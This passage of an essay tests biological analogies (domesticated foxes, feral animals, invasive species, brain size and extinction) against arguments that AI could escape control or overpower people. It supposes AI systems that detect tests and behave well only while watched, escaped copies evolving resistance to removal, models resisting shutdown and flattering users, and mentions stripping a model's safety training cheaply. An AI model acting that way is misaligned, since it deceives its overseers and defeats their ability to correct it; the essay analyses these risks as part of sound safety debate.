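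Biologists disagree about what changed in the foxes besides tameness. Some tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, and many biologists concluded that selection for tameness produces these traits as side effects. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, which had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show that some of the Canadian foxes were already friendly and had white patches. Trut and others defended the experiment, and the increase in tameness is not in serious doubt.

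The dispute is relevant to AI because Müller and colleagues also predict that selecting AI for intelligence will have a side effect, making it harder to control. Such side effects do occur in breeding, whether or not floppy ears are one. Chickens bred for rapid growth, for instance, often have weak legs and heart trouble. But selecting for one trait changes another only when the two share causes, and nobody has shown how closely intelligence and resistance to control are linked in AI.

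The foxes also did not know what the researchers were looking for, so a fox that snapped at a hand revealed its temperament. An AI system could instead detect a test and behave well only while it lasted, as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests. Selecting for good behaviour could then produce systems that are good at recognising tests, much as heavy penalties favoured fakery in Lo and Zhao's model.

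#### Feral animals

If some AI systems escaped, they would start out with the traits people had given them, but it is less clear whether they would keep them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can make an organism less able to live in the wild, yet many domesticated species have managed it.

Some bred traits last long after animals return to the wild. Dingoes descend from domesticated dogs that reached Australia more than 3,000 years ago, and most have lived without human breeders since then. Bradley Smith and Carla Litchfield (2010) found that captive dingoes could still follow a person's pointing hand to hidden food, which wolves generally find harder. Domestic pigs have smaller brains than wild boar, and feral pigs on the Galápagos had not regained the lost brain size when biologists measured them in the 1970s.

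Other traits return quickly. American mink on fur farms also evolved smaller brains, but Ann-Kathrin Pohle and colleagues (2023) found that the descendants of mink that escaped in Poland regained nearly all of the lost brain size within about 50 generations. Tameness can disappear even without genetic change. A kitten that has no contact with people in its first two months or so usually grows up afraid of them.

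Escaped AI might therefore stay obedient for a while, but its bred traits could disappear much faster than those of a feral pig, which cannot rewrite its genes. A person or an AI agent can retrain a model, and in 2023 researchers did this to remove most of the safety training from one of Meta's openly available language models for less than 200 dollars. They acted deliberately, so this was not natural selection, but it shows that bred traits may be easy to remove once other people have a copy of the model.

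### How people would know that they had lost control of selection

One unauthorised copy would show a failure of security, but not that AI was evolving. To show evolution, investigators would need to find copies that kept copying themselves without human help, inherited differences between those copies, and some variants that multiplied faster because of those differences.

Defenders might first notice this evolution when their methods became less effective. If a method that used to remove 99 per cent of unauthorised copies removed 90 per cent a few months later and then 70 per cent, the surviving copies would probably be evolving resistance. Before concluding this, investigators would have to rule out a human programmer updating the software, as people often do with computer viruses.

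Hendrycks's kind of selection would be harder to detect because no AI has to escape. Companies would still approve every release, but a harmful trait would become more common in several competitors' products even though developers tried to remove it and informed customers did not want it. The strongest sign would be companies that removed the trait but lost so much business that they brought it back.

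OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which suggests that companies will correct unwanted behavior in their models. A single case does not show that they would do so if it were very costly.

A harmful trait could also become common without selection. Several companies might use the same flawed training method, or their models might imitate the same human writing. Models that resist being shut down, for example, may be imitating human writing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to know which systems descended from which, how many copies each one left and what developers changed. Records like those Rana and Singh propose could supply this information, but only for systems whose owners kept them.

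## How much the biological record can show about AI

Both evolutionary arguments rest on a sample of how past encounters between species ended, and their proponents expect the encounter between people and machines to end in a similar way. The inference fails if the sample leaves out some outcomes, if something other than intelligence caused the outcomes it includes, or if machines differ from animals in ways that matter.

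### Species that are no longer here to count

The bias that weakens the evidence from chimpanzees and gorillas affects all evidence from species living side by side today, because such evidence leaves out the pairs in which one species eliminated the other.

We cannot work out how often one species eliminates another by counting the pairs that coexist, unless we also know how many pairs met. Suppose that 100 pairs of species meet for the first time, and that in 40 of the pairs one species eliminates the other. An ecologist who arrives later finds only the 60 coexisting pairs, and might conclude that such meetings always end peacefully. The ecologist would find the same number of coexisting pairs if 1,000 pairs had met and one species had eliminated the other in 940 of them.

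In a related debate in the 1970s, many ecologists believed that competitors coexist because competition had made them evolve different needs. When the American ecologist Joseph Connell told colleagues that he could find little competition in the field, they often replied that past evolution had already removed it. Connell (1980), in *Diversity and the coevolution of competitors, or the ghost of competition past*, called this explanation "the Ghost of Competition Past" and refused to accept it without strong evidence from field experiments. Researchers would have to show that the species had diverged, that competition was the cause, and that the difference was genetic.

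Connell knew of only one case in which anyone had done even part of this. The mussel *Mytilus edulis* lives on both sheltered and wave-beaten shores in the Atlantic. In the North Pacific, where a sturdier relative also lives, it is found mostly on sheltered ones. When a researcher removed the relative, the Pacific *M. edulis* still could not spread to the wave-beaten rocks. The difference may therefore be genetic, but nobody had shown that competition produced it.

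Connell's paper is about how species divide resources, not how often they eliminate each other, so it does not measure the bias in the invented example. But he also thought most coexisting competitors had evolved separately and already needed different things when they met. If he was right, coexistence in nature is poor evidence that competitors will adapt to each other after they meet. In that case, what AI needs when it becomes powerful matters more than any later adjustment.

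Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by counting encounters between species from the start, including those that end with a species disappearing. *Impact of timing on the invasion of synthetic bacterial communities* (2024) reports what happened when researchers introduced three species of bacteria into small laboratory communities. The invader survived in about 24 per cent of the trials, and at least one resident species disappeared in 46 per cent of those, so both happened in about 11 per cent of all trials. Someone who saw only the final communities would have found coexistence and missed these losses, as well as the failed invasions. The invading species that survived most often made up only 3 per cent of the community on average, so surviving did not mean taking over. Bacteria have no intelligence to compare, and these rates are not a forecast for AI.

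Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that people could coexist with a more intelligent species. If such a species had eliminated humanity, nobody would be here to discuss it, and as far as anyone knows, people have never met one.

The second species argument has the opposite bias. People remember the dodo and worry about gorillas, but few think about the many thousands of beetle species that coexist with humans.

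### Whether larger brains bring success

Animals that people have released in new places make a better sample, because the records include many failures. Biologists can also use these records to test whether more intelligent species do better, usually with relative brain size as the measure of intelligence.

*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) analysed 446 introductions of mammals, of which 343 produced a lasting population. Absolute brain size made no detectable difference, but species with large brains relative to their body size succeeded more often. The link held after the researchers allowed for the number of animals released, the range of habitats each species used and how closely the species were related. The estimated effect was about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.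 The number of animals released predicted success more strongly than relative brain size did.

Sol had already found the same pattern in birds in 2005, using 645 introductions of 195 species. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found it in amphibians and reptiles in every one of the world's seven major regions except Australasia.

Not all studies find that larger brains help introduced species succeed. John Drake's analysis of 39 introduced fish species, described in Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*, found that parental investment and the number of young predicted success, but brain size did not. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (2023) finds no sign that large-brained parrots are more likely to establish themselves in the United States, although the paper calls its model cursory.

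Birds that reached oceanic islands without human help also don't show the pattern. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (2018) finds that large-brained families were no more likely than others to have island species. Island birds do have larger brains than their mainland relatives, but mostly because larger brains evolved after the birds arrived, rather than because clever birds make better colonists.

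#### What brain size measures

In *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, Wang and Liu (2021) compared species by the number of published reports of birds trying new foods or feeding techniques, rather than by brain size. Their data covered 9,899 successful and 2,370 failed introductions of 247 species. Innovative species succeeded more often, and only the size of the founding population mattered more. New techniques seemed to help more than new foods. But among the 144 species with brain data, innovation had almost no correlation with brain size (−0.05).

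That result casts doubt on brain size as a measure of flexible behaviour, but it is not conclusive. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) reports tests on 203 birds of 15 species. The larger-brained species were better at extracting hidden food and used more new techniques in the wild, but they were no better at learning associations or controlling their impulses. Brain size may therefore reflect only some of the abilities that people call intelligence.

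The brain-size measurements are also unreliable. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, compared published figures for more than 1,000 bird species and found substantial disagreement. When they modelled brain size in crows and their relatives, different but defensible choices of variables led to contradictory conclusions. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that the relation between brain and body size in mammals is a curve on a logarithmic scale, not the straight line most studies assume. Sol and colleagues fitted straight lines, so someone would need to repeat their analysis with a curve to see whether the result holds.

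These studies support at most part of the second species argument, because they measure how well the newcomer did, not what happened to the animals already living there. A clever mammal that settles in without eliminating any native species counts as a success in the data, even though it is an example of coexistence. To test whether intelligence makes a species dangerous to others, researchers would have to compare the newcomers' abilities with the losses among native species.

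### Large brains and extinction risk

A weaker species' own intelligence might also protect it. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) tested this in 474 living mammal species in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. They measured extinction risk using the International Union for Conservation of Nature's categories, which run from "least concern" to "critically endangered".

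The researchers used path analysis, a method that separates a trait's direct effect from effects that pass through other traits. Large brains take a long time to grow, so large-brained mammals have longer pregnancies and wean their young later. Across the whole sample, large brains raised the risk of extinction through this slow breeding and had no detectable direct effect. In primates, larger brains were also associated with higher risk after the researchers controlled for slow breeding and low population density.

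The failure to find a direct effect is only weak evidence that there is none. In a separate check, the estimate was 0.41 with a 95 per cent interval from −1.07 to 2.11, so the effect could be a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm. The type of threat may also matter. Slow breeding was associated with higher risk among 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, but not among 40 species threatened by habitat loss without exploitation, though the second group is too small to prove much.

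Other studies of living mammals also link large brains to higher extinction risk. Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* reports that the biologist Eric Abelson found this link in several hundred species, with the highest risk among small species with large brains. In *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (2026), brain mass was the most consistent predictor of higher risk across several kinds of threat.

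The older record shows the opposite. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Abelson's later work on carnivores of the past 40 million years, in which a brain twice as large went with considerably lower odds of extinction for most species but made little difference to the largest tenth. Large brains also seem to have helped mammals survive the prehistoric extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied. *Slowly but Surely* (2025) finds that among living primates, the young survive better in larger-brained species, which partly makes up for their slower breeding.

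Abelson's explanation is that people have changed what causes extinctions. A clever animal can find new food in a drought or learn to avoid a predator, but it cannot stop people from cutting down the forest it lives in. If he is right, the intelligence that protects a species from ordinary dangers may give it little protection from a far more capable species. Being the second most intelligent beings on Earth might therefore not keep people safe. However, people can defend themselves in ways that no other mammal can, by organising, passing laws and building machines of their own.

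### Individual intelligence or accumulated culture

Human power may come mainly from what groups know rather than from individual brain size. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people came to dominate the planet because each generation inherits more know-how than any individual could work out alone.

One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose last members ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared correctly. The explorers ate it too, but without following the full method of preparation, and they grew weaker despite eating plenty. Burke and Wills died, while John King, whom the Yandruwandha took in, survived. Nothing suggests that the explorers were less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha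 had passed down through generations.

Experiments with apes fit this account. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others.

Katja Grace applied the point to AI in a 2022 essay. A genius in the Stone Age had far less power than an average person in a rich country has today, because the modern person can use what millions of others have discovered and built. A machine cleverer than any one human would therefore not automatically be more powerful than humanity. AI Impacts adds that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but has no power over people, so anyone making the second species argument has to specify which abilities bring power.

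Individual intelligence and culture are hard to separate. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013) reviews evidence that birds and primates with larger brains, or with certain larger brain regions, innovate more and use more tools. In primates, social learning increases along with these traits. An animal also has to be intelligent enough to learn a culture. Chimpanzees raised by psychologists in human homes, surrounded by language and tools, acquired very little of either.

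Machines can share knowledge too, which is the more important reply to Henrich's argument as applied to AI. A language model is trained on much of what people have written down, including Henrich's account of nardoo. Copying the model also passes on anything it learns later. If culture is the source of human power, a large group of machines that pool their discoveries could become powerful even if none of them was cleverer than a capable person.

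Still, much of people's power comes from property, legal authority and trust, which an AI cannot gain just by reading. An AI that has read every manual on chip-making does not own a factory, and no court would recognise its claim to one. It would have to be given control of the factory or take it. AI can acquire knowledge very quickly, but its access to property, authority and trust depends on what people allow, as long as people can enforce their rules. Shared culture also makes cooperation easier, since people and AI systems already use the same languages, whereas mammoths could not negotiate with their hunters.

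### Which cases to compare

A forecaster who estimates a probability from past cases has to decide which cases are similar enough to count. The two sides of the AI debate choose different cases, so they reach different forecasts.

The broadest reference class is all pairs of species. By one common estimate, there are about eight million species of animals, plants and other complex organisms, which form about 32 trillion pairs. In nearly all of these pairs, such as the walrus and the cactus, the two species never meet. The chance that one eliminates the other is therefore close to zero, but this is weak evidence about humans and AI, which already share an economy.

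A narrower comparison uses only pairs of species with a wide gap in intelligence, such as elephants and moths, or crows and earthworms. Both species usually persist, and the more intelligent one seldom determines whether the other survives, though predators that people introduced to islands are an exception. Wide-gap pairs give Richards and colleagues their best support.

An online reply to their essay objects that such gaps are still too small. It argues that intelligence usually matters less than size, numbers or poison, and that only humans are far enough ahead for it to outweigh everything else. People brought rhinos close to extinction without malice, partly because some buyers believed the horns had medicinal powers. They had weapons, vehicles and ways of tracking the animals, none of which a species only slightly cleverer than a rhino would have had. The author accepts that an unarmed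 person in a cage with a hungry lion would lose, and that intelligence did not decide most extinctions over millions of years, but thinks the past 100,000 years show that it becomes decisive once the gap is wide enough.

The idea of such a threshold fits the facts, but only one species is above it, so nobody can tell where it lies. There may also be no second threshold above humans. If people crossed the first one by acquiring language and technology, then AI is already above it too, and the difference between people and AI may not resemble the difference between people and rhinos.

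The narrowest comparison uses humans alone. Carlsmith draws on it in a 2024 remark quoted by AI Impacts: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." In this comparison the far more capable species always gained control, but humans are the only example. They have affected thousands of species, but these aren't independent cases, because the same species with the same technology is on one side of every pair. Sol and colleagues had to correct for a milder form of this problem, since related mammals tend to succeed or fail together.

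A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little one case can prove. If an event has happened k times in n trials, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it will happen next time is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of an event at one half before any trials. If the event occurs in the only trial so far, the estimate rises to two-thirds. If it occurs in all of ten trials, the estimate rises to about 92 per cent. With a single case, the forecast still depends heavily on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

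The forecast also depends on which outcome the forecaster considers. People can now win conflicts with nearly every large land animal. Most of the largest plant-eating land mammals are extinct, but fewer than 2 per cent of all mammal species have died out since 1500.

| Cases compared | Usual outcome | Forecast for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of species | The two never meet | Almost no danger | People and AI already interact |
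| Pairs with a wide gap in intelligence | Both persist, and neither controls the other | Little danger | Hardly any of these animals build technology |
| Humans and other species | Humans gain control, and some species die out | Loss of control is likely and extinction is possible | Only one species has ever been in this position |

Someone who is unsure which comparison fits can weight each by how likely it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that people would have a 90 per cent chance of losing control if AI resembles humans, and a 1 per cent chance if it resembles other clever species. A person who finds the two equally likely would put the overall risk at about 46 per cent, while a person who gives the human comparison only a one in ten chance would put it at about 10 per cent. More research on animals would do little to settle this disagreement, which is about what AI systems are like.

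### How designed machines differ from species

At least five differences between species and designed machines affect the forecast, and they do not all push it in the same direction.

- Chosen goals: No prey animal ever chose what its predator would want. People choose the objectives they train AI systems on, which makes coexistence more likely if the training works. But some people want to dominate others. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* (2023) expects AI to arrive gradually, through hybrids such as a company with a human owner and machines that do its research and daily work. In such a company the owner could supply the ambition that the machines lack.

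- Copying: This difference mostly increases the danger. Small founding populations often die out through bad luck, which helps to explain why the number of animals released mattered so much in the studies of introduced species. AI systems can avoid this stage, because an engineer can start thousands of trained copies at once. The copies also share their weaknesses, however, so a defender who finds a flaw in one has found it in all of them.

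- Speed of change: This also makes the animal record look too reassuring. AI systems can change much faster than the hunters to whom the large mammals failed to adapt, while a law may take years to pass. Speed can help people too, if developers use it to correct faults.

- No fixed niche: A lion cannot switch to eating grass, but designers can change what a machine does and what it runs on. This could work in either direction. The Scientific American article points out that bacteria survived the rise of animals and plants, and that some of them found new homes in animals' guts. Machines do not need oxygen or food, so the article hopes they might go and mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people. The precedent is weak, because bacteria are tiny, breed fast and live almost everywhere, none of which is true of people. And a machine that can move into any niche can also move into those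 that people depend on.

- Makers who can test and correct: This is the best reason to expect a better outcome than the gorillas had. AI Impacts quotes a 2015 talk in which Nick Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had never "flicked the off switch to humanity". His answer was that humans are intelligent adversaries who foresee threats and plan around them. But those species also never had a switch to flick, and they never inspected early humans or decided how many there should be. Developers can do all of this with AI, at least until a system becomes able to evade them.

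Competition could stop people from using their ability to correct the machines. The Scientific American article describes two hypothetical states run by AI, in which people no longer do any work that matters to the economy. One devotes itself to its citizens' comfort, while the other spends less on its people and more on technology, grows stronger and may eventually take over the first. The second state's citizens might still be able to correct their machines, but the state would lose its lead if they did.

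As long as developers can find and repair faults in AI, copying and speed help to spread the repairs. If developers lose that ability, copying and speed would spread the faults instead, and people would have much less time to respond than the mammoths did.
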